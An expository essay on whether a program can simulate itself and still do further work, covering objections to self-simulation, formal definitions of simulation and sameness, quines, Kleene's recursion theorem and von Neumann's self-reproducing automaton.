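# Can a program simulate itself and still do something more?

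## The question, and the case that self-simulation is contradictory

In self-simulation, a system runs a model of itself. By contrast, an emulator on a laptop simulates a different system, reproducing step by step what an old games console would do with a given cartridge. The emulator is the *host*, the system that simulates, and the console is the *guest*, the system being simulated. In self-simulation, the host and the guest are the same. It is disputed whether a system can simulate itself faithfully and, if it can, whether the host could do anything besides run the guest, such as use the result to decide its next step.

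Researchers still give opposite answers. Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022) argue in *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* that logic alone rules out an exact simulation of the universe by a computer inside it. In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) uses a theorem about programs to prove that we could, mathematically, be a simulation we are running ourselves. Both papers are about universes, but the same difficulty arises for a program of a few lines, which is much easier to reason about.

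### Programs, inputs and runs

A *program* is a finite list of instructions, and its *input* is the data it starts from. For example, this three-line program works on a single number: (1) if the number is zero, stop; (2) subtract one; (3) go back to line 1. With 3 as its input, it counts down to zero. A program's *state* at any moment is everything that determines what happens next, which in this example is the current number and the line to be carried out. The program begins in the state "line 1, number 3" and moves to "line 2, number 3". A *run* is the whole sequence of states on a given input, and the run on 3 has ten states. The program *halts* when it reaches the instruction to stop, and its *output* is the data it leaves behind, here the number 0. Some programs never halt. If line 2 added one instead of subtracting one, the number would climb from 3 forever.

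A program's text and a run of it are very different in size. The three lines above stay the same length whatever the input, while the run on an input of one million has more than three million states.

A program's text is a string of characters, so it can also serve as data. Theorists usually work with the Turing machine, which *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017) defines as an abstract machine with no memory limits that manipulates characters by fixed rules. A Turing machine can take its own description as input, often without any problem. For example, a program that counts the characters in a text can count the characters in its own text.

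An *interpreter* is a program that carries out the steps of another program, given that program's text and an input. To run the countdown on 3, an interpreter records the current line and number, looks up the line, does the subtraction or the jump, and updates the record. As *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (Durand, Romashchenko and Shen, 2009) points out, the interpreter can read the program's text at any time. It can also call itself on a different program. So a program can handle its own text, and it can run other programs. The objections arise when a program is supposed to run its own text.

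There are at least four objections to self-simulation, and people who find it absurd tend to switch between them. Writing them out as premises makes them easier to tell apart.

### Regress

1. A faithful simulation of a system reproduces everything that the system does.
2. The host is running a simulation of itself.
3. So the guest is also running a simulation of itself, and so is the guest inside that guest, with no last member.
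4. No finite machine can run infinitely many simulations.
5. So no finite machine can faithfully simulate itself.

Neukart and colleagues give a version of this argument for the universe. They distinguish a simulation "from without", in which the computer's state is decoupled from the universe it models, from a simulation "from within", which has to include the computer. In the second case, the simulated computer must also simulate the universe and itself, and so must the computer inside that simulation. They argue that either the first computer runs out of memory and processing capacity at some point, or a computer further down the chain has too little left to start the next simulation.

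If every guest contains another guest, there seems to be no bottom level at which anyone could finish describing what the host is simulating. Premise 4 can hide this second objection, which isn't about resources, so a machine with unlimited memory would not obviously avoid it.

An endless series is a fault only if something has to complete it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas discussed a similar series in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961). A conscious being that knows something also knows that it knows it, and so on for as long as anyone cares to ask. Lucas did not think this regress vicious. In his view, a conscious being can go on without being "an infinite sequence of selves and super-selves". Lucas was writing about minds and denied that machines share their unity. Still, the distinction between being able to go on and having to finish matters for programs too, since an instruction to repeat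 something for ever takes only a line to write.

### Surplus

This objection bears most directly on whether the host can do "something more".

1. A faithful simulation of a program does what that program does, no more and no less.
2. The host runs the guest and also does some further work.
3. The guest does not do that further work.
4. If two programs do different things, they are not the same program.
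5. So the guest is not the host, and what the host is simulating is some lesser program.

Suppose a chess program contains a model of a chess program and uses it to look for mistakes. The model only picks moves, but the whole program also checks them. According to this argument, the model is at most a model of the part that picks moves, and calling this self-simulation confuses that part with the whole program. The program can avoid the objection by doing nothing except run the model, but then the simulation is of no use to it.

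Lucas came close to this argument while defending the much larger claim that minds are not machines. He took Gödel's theorem to show that for any consistent machine able to do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that the machine cannot produce as true but a person can see is true. A defender of machines may reply by building a better machine that does produce the formula. Lucas answered that the better machine has an unprovable formula of its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes the exchange as a series of moves in which the defender proposes a machine with specification S, Lucas produces the formula for S, the defender retreats to S′, and Lucas produces the formula for S′.

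Late in the paper he applied the same thought to self-knowledge. He wrote that a machine can "consider" its own performance in a manner of speaking, but that if it takes that performance into account it becomes a different machine, "the old machine with a 'new part' added". Logicians have mostly rejected his conclusion about minds, but the remark about the new part does not depend on it. The remark is a short version of the surplus argument, because the part that does the considering was not in the machine being considered.

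An obvious repair is to put the new part into the guest as well. The guest then does the further work too, so premise 3 is false. But the host also runs a guest, so a guest that does everything the host does must run one as well, and the regress argument applies. Keeping the host's extra work without the regress requires questioning premise 4 instead. The countdown program does different things on 3 and on 5 but is the same program both times, so "the same program" must mean something looser than "doing the same things at this moment". How much looser depends on the definition, and there are several candidates.

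### Storage

1. A perfect simulation of a system holds, at each moment, all the data that the system holds.
2. The host needs some data besides the guest's, if only to keep track of how far the simulation has got.
3. If the guest is the host, the host holds all of its own data and some more.
4. Nothing holds more data than it holds.
5. So no system perfectly simulates itself.

For example, a machine with eight memory cells would need eight for the copy of itself and at least one for the bookkeeping, or at least nine in total. Adding a ninth cell does not help, because the copy then needs nine and the bookkeeping still needs at least one more.

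Christopher Maloney gave an early statement of this argument in *Re: Fwd: COUNTERFACTUALS/Implementations* (Maloney, 1999), a message he sent on 9 July 1999 to the everything-list, a mailing list on the idea that all possible universes exist. He was answering a correspondent who traced consciousness to a kind of infinite recursion of self-reflection. Maloney distrusted any hint of magic in self-reference. He wrote that thinking about something means building an internal model of it, and that such models are always simplified. In his view, a perfect self-simulation would have to emulate the system's own program and also duplicate all of its internal data, and he called the duplication "obviously impossible". He did not explain why, but the premises above are one possible explanation.

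Maloney also conceded that an AI might, in principle, know all of its own internal workings down to the lowest level, and denied only that it could simulate itself. He later wrote that a conscious entity can never perfectly know itself, which sounds like a withdrawal of that concession. The two remarks are consistent if "workings" means the program and its rules, while perfect self-knowledge also includes all the data of the moment. On that reading, Maloney accepted that a system could have its own program text but denied that it could have a full copy of its own state. He concluded that people use a simplified model when they think about themselves, just as they do when they think about a cat or a poem.

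A week earlier, Maloney had joined a discussion of "seed AI", a program meant to improve its own code. *Re: Seed AI* (1999) quotes an exchange in which Emlyn O'Regan worried that optimising code so that it gets better at optimising code was circular and empty, which is a weaker charge than contradiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was proposing the idea, replied that it only sounds circular. He said the task breaks up into many different subproblems, and an earlier program, EURISKO, had already used heuristics to improve heuristics without becoming unproductive. Seed AI needs only the part Maloney conceded, because a program that edits its own text needs that text, which is short, and not a second copy of everything in its memory.

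The idea that nothing can fully contain an account of itself is older than these lists. *but our brain can't understand the picture* (2020), a short blog post, quotes Friedrich Hayek's book *The Sensory Order* (1952), where Hayek called the idea of the mind explaining itself "a logical contradiction". The post also quotes his principle that an apparatus of classification cannot explain anything more complex than itself. As quoted, this principle does not make self-explanation contradictory, since nothing is more complex than itself. Hayek needs the stronger claim that the apparatus must be *more* complex than whatever it explains. Premise 2 of the storage argument is the corresponding claim about data.

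Neukart and colleagues press the point with physics. They put the number of particles in the universe at between 10^78 and 10^82, and a computer that simulated the universe from within would have to represent every one of them, its own included. One bit per particle would not do. Merely to say which of 110 electron orbitals is in question takes 6.8 bits, and the authors think it reasonable to assume that only an identical quantum system could encode the full complexity of a quantum system. They also report a result that pulls the other way. By current theory a black hole one centimetre across could store 10^66 bits, so a device that simulated *a* universe might be far smaller than anyone now imagines. They do not think that this rescues a simulation of *the* universe, which has black holes in it that the device would also have to simulate. (Even at one bit per particle, that black hole would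 be too small by a factor of at least a trillion.)

### Contrariness

Maloney's correspondent had raised a different difficulty. If one thinker can predict another, can a thinker also predict his own thoughts? "Obviously yes and no," the correspondent wrote, because as soon as he makes the prediction he also has the thought. The prediction is itself part of the thinking he is trying to predict.

Neukart and colleagues turn this into an argument about timing. Suppose a computer inside the universe starts at noon to calculate the state of the universe at one o'clock, including its own state, and finishes at ten past twelve. If someone then asks it for the state at two o'clock, the new calculation changes its memory, so its state at one o'clock differs from the one it predicted. They conclude that a computer inside the universe cannot exactly predict that universe's future. They allow that,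 other constraints aside, a simulation that merely kept pace with events would give correct results.

This version has a weak spot. A complete prediction of one o'clock would have covered the second request and the computer's response to it, so the error may show only that the first prediction left something out. The stricter form of the argument closes that gap by building the response into the machine:

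1. Suppose that any system of a certain kind can work out its own output, by simulating itself, before it gives that output.
2. Some system of that kind can answer yes or no and follows the rule: simulate yourself, then give the opposite answer.
3. If the simulation ends in yes, the system answers no, and if it ends in no, the system answers yes.
4. Either way the simulation was wrong about the system's output.
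5. So the supposition is false.

These premises assume that the simulation's answer arrives first. They place no limit on the machine's memory or speed, and the problem remains even if the guest has every part of the host, including the contrary rule. The storage argument doesn't assume this, so it would apply even to a simulation that lagged a year behind. The four arguments therefore need different answers, and a reply that defeats one can leave the other three as strong as before.

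## What counts as simulating, and what counts as the same program

All four arguments rely on the words "simulation" and "same" without a precise definition of either. Both words can be defined precisely, and the surplus argument then holds for some senses of "same" and fails for others.

### When one system simulates another

A *transition system* is a set of states and a rule that takes each state to the next one. The three-line countdown is a transition system, and so is any Turing machine. *Computational Dynamical Systems* (Cotler and Rezchikov, 2024) defines what it means for one machine to simulate another. It points out that computer science rests on this idea, yet textbooks offer no general definition of it. Textbooks usually give an example instead, a universal machine that can run every other machine.

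Write g for the guest's rule and h for the host's rule. A *decoder* D reads host states as guest states. Many host states may stand for nothing, but every guest state needs at least one host state that stands for it. An *encoder* E picks one such host state for each guest state, so that the simulation has somewhere to start. The encoder and the decoder together make up the *encoding*. The host simulates the guest if, for every host state x that stands for a guest state,

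D(h^τ(x)) = g(D(x)).

Here h^τ(x) is the host's state τ steps after x. The left side updates the host and then decodes the result, while the right side decodes x first and then updates the guest by one step. Both must give the same guest state. If they always do, repeating the procedure lets the host simulate the guest for any number of guest steps.

The *slowdown* τ is the number of host steps spent on one guest step. *Intrinsic Simulations and Universality in Automata Networks* (2022) fixes τ in advance for finite networks of simple units. *Hierarchy and Expansiveness in Two-Dimensional Subshifts of Finite Type* (2016) does the same for a class of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same local rule, and also requires that the host states in between not stand for any guest state. Cotler and Rezchikov let τ vary with the state of the host, which suits interpreters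 because they take longer over some instructions than others.

### A two-bit counter in a larger machine

Suppose the guest is a two-bit counter that goes from 00 to 01, 10, 11 and back to 00. The host has four bits: two counter bits, a carry bit and a lamp. It can change only one counter bit per step. If the carry bit is 0, the host flips the right counter bit, and if that bit went from 1 to 0, the host also sets the carry bit to 1. If the carry bit is 1, the host flips the left counter bit and sets the carry bit back to 0. It also toggles the lamp at every step.

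| Host step | Counter bits | Carry bit | Lamp | Guest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 0 | off | 00 |
| 1 | 01 | 0 | on | 01 |
| 2 | 00 | 1 | off | none |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | on | 10 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | off | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | on | none |
| 6 | 00 | 0 | off | 00 |

The decoder returns the counter bits when the carry bit is 0 and returns nothing when it is 1. Without that exception, the simulation would be incorrect at step 2, where the counter bits are 00 while the guest is changing from 01 to 10.

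The host state at step 1 decodes to 01, and one guest step from there gives 10. Two host steps from step 1 lead to step 3, which also decodes to 10, so the condition holds at 01. The other three cases work the same way. The host needs one step to get from 00 to 01 or from 10 to 11, and two steps when there is a carry, so the slowdown varies between one and two host steps per guest step.

Two host states stand for each guest state, one with the lamp on and one with it off, and the condition has to hold for all eight host states. That includes 01 with the lamp off, which the host never reaches from the starting state in the table. The condition holds there too, because the lamp doesn't affect how the counter and carry bits change.

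### Why every system simulates itself

If the guest is the host itself, each state can stand for itself and the slowdown can be one. The condition then becomes h(x) = h(x), which is true of every system. *Intrinsic Simulations and Universality in Automata Networks* notes that simulation is a *pre-order*, meaning that every system simulates itself, and that if A simulates B and B simulates C, then A simulates C. Fixed slowdowns multiply along such a chain.

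So self-simulation is not contradictory in itself. But with this encoding, the host "simulates itself" only in the sense that it runs, which doesn't help if we want it to use the result. A self-simulation is *nontrivial* if the guest occupies only part of the host and the host also does work other than updating the guest.

The four-bit machine meets both requirements with the counter as its guest, since the decoder ignores the lamp and the lamp keeps switching. But the machine isn't simulating itself, because the counter is a different machine. If the guest had to have all sixteen of the host's states to count as the same, nothing would be left over for a lamp. This is a small example of the storage argument, which depends on a very strict sense of "the same", and there are looser ones.

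### Rocks, walls and tally marks

There is a problem with the definition as it stands. Nothing in it limits the encoding, and with no limit almost anything simulates anything.

Cotler and Rezchikov show this with a machine that can only make tally marks. Its tape starts with a description of some state s of a universal machine, and the tally machine adds a 1 at each step. The decoder counts the 1s and runs the universal machine from s for that many steps. The condition holds for every s, so by the bare definition, a machine that only makes tally marks simulates a machine that can run any program. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* gets the same result from a list of consecutive integers, by letting the integer N stand for step N of any chosen machine. According to the post, this mapping only lists the steps of the computation.

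Philosophers ran into the same problem with physical objects. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton, a machine with a finite set of states. Chalmers goes through the construction in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). Take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07, in seven one-minute stages. Radiation from its surroundings keeps changing the rock, so it is never in the same total state twice. Suppose the automaton alternates between two states, A and B. Let A stand for any state the rock was in during minutes one, three, five and seven, and B for any state it was in during minutes two, four and six. The rock has then gone through ABABABA, as the automaton would. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input.

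The philosopher John Searle similarly wrote, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, that the wall behind his back is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same formal structure as WordStar. He added that if the wall is big enough, it is also running every other program.

If Putnam and Searle were right, every program would always be simulating every program, including itself, so it would be pointless to ask which programs can simulate themselves.

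### What a simulation has to get right

Chalmers replied that Putnam's rock reproduces only one *trace* of the automaton, meaning the states of a single run. A system implements the automaton only if, for every transition from A to B in the automaton's table, it would go from a state standing for A to a state standing for B, however it got to the first state. This includes transitions that never come up. The four-bit machine passes this test, as the case of 01 with the lamp off shows. The rock fails because Putnam's mapping is built from what happened to it between 12:00 and 12:07, and nothing follows from that mapping about what the rock would have done under slightly different conditions.

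Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered that every open system implements the trace of a given automaton over a finite stretch of time, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. Chalmers had already granted something close to this. He and Bishop disagree about whether traces are enough for a theory of the mind. A trace is clearly not enough for useful self-simulation, because a program that uses a model of itself to decide what to do next has to run the model on cases that have not come up yet.

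Chalmers also found that his own test is easier to pass than it looks. Suppose a rock contains a *clock*, a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a *dial*, a part that stays at whatever setting it has. The spare dial settings can stand for the states the actual run leaves out, so the rock implements every automaton that takes no input. A system implements an automaton that does take input if it has a dial, a memory of every input so far, and the right outputs. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs zero on every input with one that works out whether its input is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the simple machine is given a dial and a memory of its inputs, it implements the prime-tester.

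Chalmers found this result counterintuitive, so he used automata whose states have parts, with each part corresponding to a separate region of the physical system. A construction like Putnam's then has to copy the whole state into every part at every step. With three parts, the system triples in size at each step and is about 5 × 10^47 times as large after 100 steps, which is impossible for any realistic system. Chalmers admitted that his definition still allows such a construction as a logical possibility, and that the requirement for separate regions may be too strict for computers that move data around in memory.

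Chalmers's test in its basic form does not rule out the tally machine, because the machine meets the condition for every starting state, including those it never visits. The problem is that the decoder does all the computing. To address this, Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, proposed a limit on the translation. Suppose someone claims that a computation that plays chess is equivalent to one that simulates a waterfall. Aaronson considers the claim empty unless they can give the translation within a model of computation too weak to solve the chess or waterfall problem by itself.

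Cotler and Rezchikov build a limit of this kind into their definition. The length of the guest state has to set a bound on the time that the encoder and the decoder take. They explain the reason with a rough inequality:

max{complexity of host, complexity of decoder} ≥ complexity of guest.

If the decoder is as complex as the guest, the inequality holds for any host, so we learn nothing about the host from the simulation. If the decoder is simpler than the guest, the host must be at least as complex as the guest. The tally machine breaks the limit. If the universal machine leaves a state s unchanged, the decoder always outputs s but must process more and more tally marks, so the length of s cannot bound the decoder's running time.

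Both restrictions are necessary. The limit on how hard decoding can be rules out the tally machine, even though it covers every run. That limit doesn't rule out a recording of one run, which is easy to decode, so the definition must also require a simulation to cover every run.

The limit on computing time does not exclude ordinary interpreters. A standard universal machine with three tapes takes on the order of T log T steps to run T steps of its guest, and its encoder and decoder take time proportional to the length of the guest state. In the forum thread *Can our universe contain a perfect simulation of itself*, the original poster considered letting an arbitrary string "encode" the universe, because some machine would print out the universe when given that string. They rejected this as cheating because it moves the work outside the universe. As someone noted in reply, the decoding procedure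 does some of the work in any encoding, so the restriction is on how much work the decoder does.

*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) checks a famous case, Rule 110, against this standard. Rule 110 is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Earlier researchers had proved that Rule 110 can run any program, but their proof used a chain of intermediate machines, and nobody had worked out how much computation the encoding required. Cotler and colleagues found that the encoding time and the slowdown grow only polynomially, so Rule 110 still counts as able to run any program under this standard.

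Cotler and colleagues also found that the definition of universality can change the answer to a question about self-reference. A cellular automaton can be called universal if it can run any program within a bounded region or, more strictly, if it can simulate every other cellular automaton of its dimension while keeping neighbouring cells next to each other. Every automaton that is universal in the stricter sense can support self-replicating patterns that do more than copy themselves. But they built one that can run any program and cannot support such patterns. Its mobile computing heads halt whenever they meet each other or each other's tracks, so they cannot pass information on.

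Searle would not accept that restrictions of this kind settle the matter. He thought that a tighter definition could probably block the claim about the wall, but that this would not help. In his view there are no 0s and 1s in physics until somebody assigns them, so computation is never an intrinsic feature of a physical object. Chalmers's answer was that most physical systems implement several automata, and an observer can choose which of them to talk about, but whether a system implements a particular automaton is a matter of fact. The question about programs does not depend on who is right. A host program and a guest program are both formal systems to begin with. Once someone has stated an encoding, it is a mathematical question whether the encoding satisfies the condition. (Whole universes are a harder case, and Wolpert gives a definition of his own for them.)

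### Five senses of "the same"

Even with an exact definition of simulation, "the guest is the same as the host" can mean at least five things. For each sense, the table gives a case where it holds but the next one down fails. In the last row, the sense that fails is the first one in the table.

| What is the same | Example | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Python 2 and Python 3 each carry out "print(7/2)" | Input-output function: Python 2 prints 3 and Python 3 prints 3.5 |
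| Input-output function | Chalmers's zero-outputter and his prime-tester | Text |
| Text and input | A dice-rolling program, started twice with no input | Run: the rolls differ |
| Run | The countdown from 3 on two laptops | Physical process |
| Physical process | A laptop runs an interpreter that is running the countdown | Text: the process is a run of the interpreter and also a run of the countdown |

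Besides the program's text, the Python example depends on the interpreter, and the dice example depends on a source of random numbers. If the interpreter is fixed and there is no randomness, the same text always computes the same function, and each input always produces the same run. But many different texts compute the same function.

"The same run" can also mean either the same sequence of states or the same state at each moment. A guest could go through the same states as its host without ever being in the same state at the same moment, just as two cinemas that start the same film ten minutes apart show the same frames at different times.

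### The surplus argument again

According to the surplus argument, a host that does further work cannot be simulating itself, because the guest does not do that work, and programs that do different things are not the same program. To test this, suppose the chess program takes two inputs, a position and the word *pick* or *check*. On *pick*, it picks a move. On *check*, it runs its own text on the same position with the word *pick*, looks for mistakes in the resulting move, and gives a corrected one. This example assumes for now that a program can access its own text.

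If "the same program" means the same text, the premise that programs doing different things are different programs is false. The host and the guest run the same text but do different things because the host's input is *check* and the guest's is *pick*, just as the countdown does different things on 3 and on 5. The regress does not start either, because a guest with the input *pick* never reaches the instruction to run a guest of its own. So, in this sense, the chess program simulates itself and also does something more.

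If "the same program" means the same input-output function, whether the argument works depends on what "doing different things" means. If it means giving different outputs for the same input, then programs that do different things do compute different functions. But the argument only compares the host's output on *check* with the guest's output on *pick*, which does not show that the two programs differ in this way. If it means doing different internal work, the premise is false, because the zero-outputter and the prime-tester do very different work and compute the same function.

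If "the same program" means the same text and the same input, the guest also gets the word *check*. Its instructions and data are then the same as the host's, so the premise that it does not do the further work is false, at least if it runs for long enough. But the guest also runs a guest of its own, so the regress returns. *singularity logic loop*, a post to the Extropians mailing list, describes this situation. If an AI simulates humanity at the moment when humans are about to build the AI, the simulated humans will build one too, and that AI will have to simulate humanity in turn. The post calls this "an apparent contradiction", asks whether it really is one, and then imagines a simulated world in which the AI mysteriously fails to emerge. The AI's absence would stop the nesting by giving the guest a different situation from the host's, as the word *pick* does for the chess program.

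If "the same program" means the same run, matched moment by moment, the surplus argument succeeds. A guest cannot always mirror its host's exact state while the host does extra work, because the two are in different states whenever the host is doing something the guest is not. The argument does not rule out a guest with the same text or the same function as its host. It also does not address whether a guest could go through its host's whole run at a different time.

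If "the same program" means the same physical process, then the guest is not the same program as the host, because the guest's updates are only part of what the host's hardware does. This doesn't refute the claim that a program can run itself, because people who make that claim don't mean that the guest's updates are everything the machine does.

The argument is persuasive because it moves from a claim about runs ("doing different things") to a claim that is normally about texts or functions ("the same program"). Lucas's remark about the new part is correct for the case he had in mind, since adding a part to a machine changes its description. But it does not apply to a program whose text contained the part from the start.

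A lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare recording illustrates the same intuition with factories. A car factory has to contain all the complexity of a car, plus robots and tools. So a factory that makes factories seems impossible at first, since it would need the full instructions for a factory plus extra manufacturing equipment. But the robots and tools are parts of the factory, so the instructions already cover them. The difficulty is that the instructions are also part of the factory, so they have to include their own description. This problem is unrelated to the extra work.

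### Whether a perfect simulation is the real thing

So far the guest has been a model of a program, but some people hold that a perfect model of a computation is the same thing as the computation. *Dreams of AIXI* extends this view to whole universes. AIXI is a theoretical agent that predicts by searching through all the programs consistent with what it has observed. According to the post, running this search on an infinite machine would actually create all the universes it models, including conscious inhabitants. One commenter replied with the opposite postulate, that "simulation does not create things". Searle holds a similar position, which SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university lecture notes, gives as the slogan "Simulation is not duplication", with the example that a model of the weather is not the weather.

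For programs, the view that a perfect simulation is the real thing looks correct, whatever the truth about minds and universes. A simulated countdown does count down, and a simulated addition gives the actual sum. The weather example is convincing because a storm has to be made of air and water, so simulated rain does not make anything wet. A, countdown can run on anything that goes through the right states and would have gone through the right states from other starting points. Any host that meets the condition and both restrictions does this. Chalmers likewise accepts that a system can implement one program by implementing another program that implements it.

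Even if a perfect simulation of a program just is that program running, a program can simulate itself and still do something more. Under the encoding in which every state stands for itself, a program that simulates itself is just running. A nontrivial self-simulation, however, involves two real runs of the same text. The chess program's run on *pick* is as real as any other run on *pick*, and it takes place inside a run on *check* that has further steps. Because the guest is a real run, a host that learns what its own text does by exact simulation has to carry out every step of the guest in addition to its own work.

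## How a program can contain its own full text

A chess program that checks its own moves by running its own text has to get that text from somewhere. The program could contain it, but then the program would seem to have to be longer than itself. In Python 3, for example, print('hello') writes the word hello on the screen. To write out its whole text this way, a program would need all of that text between the quotation marks. The text can't fit there, because the program also includes the nine characters of print(''). Making the quotation longer doesn't help, because it makes the program longer by the same amount.

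This is correct about literal copies. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* accepts that no finite system can contain itself as a proper part, but points out that a description doesn't have to be a copy. A rule for working out the system is enough. So a program can store only part of its text, along with instructions for working out the rest.

### A program that prints itself

These two lines of Python do that:

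```
d = 'print("d =", repr(d)); print(d)'
print("d =", repr(d)); print(d)
```

Line 1 stores a string of 31 characters under the name d. The computer does not run the text between the outer quotation marks. The string is identical to line 2.

Line 2 contains two instructions. The first writes "d =" and then the string in quotation marks, as produced by repr(d), which gives line 1. The second writes the string without quotation marks, which gives line 2. The output therefore matches the program character for character. Programmers call a program like this a *quine*.

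The two lines have 68 characters in total, so the stored string is less than half of the program. It does not describe line 1, where it is stored, so the program recovers that line by putting quotation marks around the string.

The program writes the same string twice, once with quotation marks and once without. If someone runs the output, the computer carries out the unquoted copy as instructions and only stores the quoted copy as data.

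Printing is not the only thing a program can do with its text. The following version puts its text together under the name me, using chr(10) for the line break, and then counts the characters:

```
d = 'me = "d = " + repr(d) + chr(10) + d; print(len(me))'
me = "d = " + repr(d) + chr(10) + d; print(len(me))
```

The program prints 109, its own length if the line break counts as one character. The counting instruction is further work in the surplus argument's sense, yet the text stored in `me` includes it. Anyone who adds a new job to line 2 also adds it to the string, so the job appears twice and no third copy is needed.

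At that moment the computer's memory holds the program and a second copy of its text. This doesn't conflict with the storage argument, which is about a program's full state rather than its text.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that something similar is possible in any ordinary programming language. His theorem and its complete proof took up the last two lines of a section in a short note, according to *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010).

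Let p(q, d) stand for the output of a program p on two inputs, q and d, either of which can be the text of a program. The *recursion theorem* is as follows:

For every program p with two inputs, there is a program e with one input such that, for every d, **e(d) = p(e, d)**.

On the left, e runs on the input d. On the right, p runs on the text of e and the input d. The equals sign means that either both sides give the same output or neither halts. So a programmer can write p assuming that its first input will be the text of e, and e then behaves like p with that text already supplied.

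The proof depends on a simpler result, the *s-m-n theorem*. It concerns a program s, the *specialiser*, which takes a two-input program and a value for the first input, and writes a new program with that value built in:

s(q, a)(d) = q(a, d).

Here s(q, a) is the text of the new program, and s(q, a)(d) is its output on d. If q adds two numbers and a is 3, the specialiser writes a program that adds 3 to its input. In the theorem's name, m is the number of inputs the specialiser fixes and n is the number it leaves open, and both are one here.

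A specialiser is easy to write. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (Jones, 2013) gives one for a small language in which every program begins by reading its inputs. The specialiser replaces the instruction that reads the first input with one that sets that input to the chosen value, and leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

Here is the proof. Given p, write a program t with two inputs that does the following:

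t(q, d) = p(s(q, q), d).

In words, t takes a program text q, specialises q to its own text, and runs p on the result and d. We know that t exists because p and s are both programs, and t only has to carry out one after the other. Now let

e = s(t, t).

This is t specialised to its own text. For any input d:

1. e(d) = s(t, t)(d), by the definition of e.
2. s(t, t)(d) = t(t, d), because that is what the specialiser does.
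3. t(t, d) = p(s(t, t), d), by the definition of t, with t as the value of q.
4. p(s(t, t), d) = p(e, d), by the definition of e again.

So e(d) = p(e, d), which completes the proof.

Nothing in the proof is infinite or circular. The programmer writes t before e exists, and t doesn't mention e. But many people find the proof hard to motivate. Moschovakis reports that when some of Kleene's students asked him how he had found it, he replied, perhaps not seriously, that he had just "fiddled around" with the s-m-n theorem.

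### The self-printing program as a special case

Suppose p ignores its second input and outputs its first, so that p(q, d) = q. The recursion theorem then gives a program e with e(d) = p(e, d) = e, so e prints its own text on every input d.

Jones also writes out e in full, and it has the same structure as the Python example. The program e reads d, sets q to a quotation of t, specialises q to itself, and then carries out the instructions of p. The quotation corresponds to line 1 of the Python program, and the instructions after it correspond to line 2. e contains two copies of the instructions of p and of the specialiser, one in the quotation and one in the working part, which makes it longer than p but still finite.

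Other choices of p give other programs. If p outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise, then e outputs 1 for its own text and 0 for everything else. For the chess program, we write a p that, when given *check*, passes its first input to an interpreter along with the position and the word *pick*. The theorem turns this p into a program that passes its own text to the interpreter.

The logician Lawrence Moss found a variant of the proof that produces a self-printing program even more quickly. As Jones describes it, Moss uses a program called diag, which takes the text of a program r and writes a new program that runs r on r's own text. Given its own text, diag writes a program that runs diag on the text of diag. Running this new program repeats the computation that produced it, so it prints its own text.

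The proof of the recursion theorem never uses an interpreter. Jones carries out the construction in TINY, a language by Guillaume Bonfante and Benjamin Greenbaum that has no loops and no tests. A TINY program can only store values, take them apart and put them together, so it cannot interpret an ordinary language, but it can still construct its own text. Getting the text is therefore much simpler than running it.

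### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine like itself out of simple parts. He noticed two conflicting intuitions. Living things reproduce, and over time their descendants have become more complicated than they were. But a machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes, since it seems to need both a complete description of the product and rules for assembling it. The same worry applies to a text that contains itself, or a factory that makes factories.

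Von Neumann imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of elementary parts float in large numbers. His design has three machines and a tape:

- The *constructor*, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the parts.
- The *copier*, B, makes a copy of any description, without needing to understand it.
- The *controller*, C, makes A build the machine that the tape describes, makes B copy the tape, puts the copy into the new machine, and releases it.

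Let D be A, B and C together. If the tape describes a machine X, D builds X and gives it a copy of the description. When X is D itself, D builds another D with its own copy of D's description, so the result is the same as the original, including the tape.

The description covers D but not the tape itself. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that a description cannot describe itself, so the automaton has to copy the description as well as translate it. Copying also removes the difficulty about the factory. The factory's instructions do not have to describe themselves, because the factory can contain a machine that copies them, and the instructions can describe that machine like any other.

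Von Neumann denied that there was a vicious circle. He specified A, B and C in terms that apply to any description, and only then wrote the description of D. Attaching the tape to D doesn't change D, so the description remains correct.

His automaton works in the same way as the self-printing program and Kleene's proof:

| | Python program | Kleene's proof | Von Neumann's automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
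| Description | The string d | The text of t | The tape that describes D |
| Use as instructions | Line 2 writes d without quotation marks | The specialiser keeps the instructions of t as working code | The constructor builds D |
| Use as data | Line 2 writes d in quotation marks | The specialiser inserts t as a fixed value | The copier copies the tape |

The copier is essential. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) considers a constructor that has a description of itself but does not copy it. It builds another constructor, but the new one has no description to work from, so reproduction stops there unless something in the environment supplies one. The paper also points out that von Neumann did not specify every cell of his later design, which was for a grid of cells with 29 possible states each. The paper conjectures that some complete version of the design meets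 the paper's formal definition of self-reproduction.

*Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) gives a small, fully specified example. The host is a network of simplified neurons that runs a program of 27 instructions. Twenty decode a recipe into the string it describes, one rewinds the tape, and six copy the recipe. When the recipe describes the host's own wiring and memory, the output contains everything needed to rebuild the host, and the paper proves that every later generation is identical to the first. The program thus writes out the contents of a memory as well as a text, but these are the contents the host started with, not the ones it has while writing.

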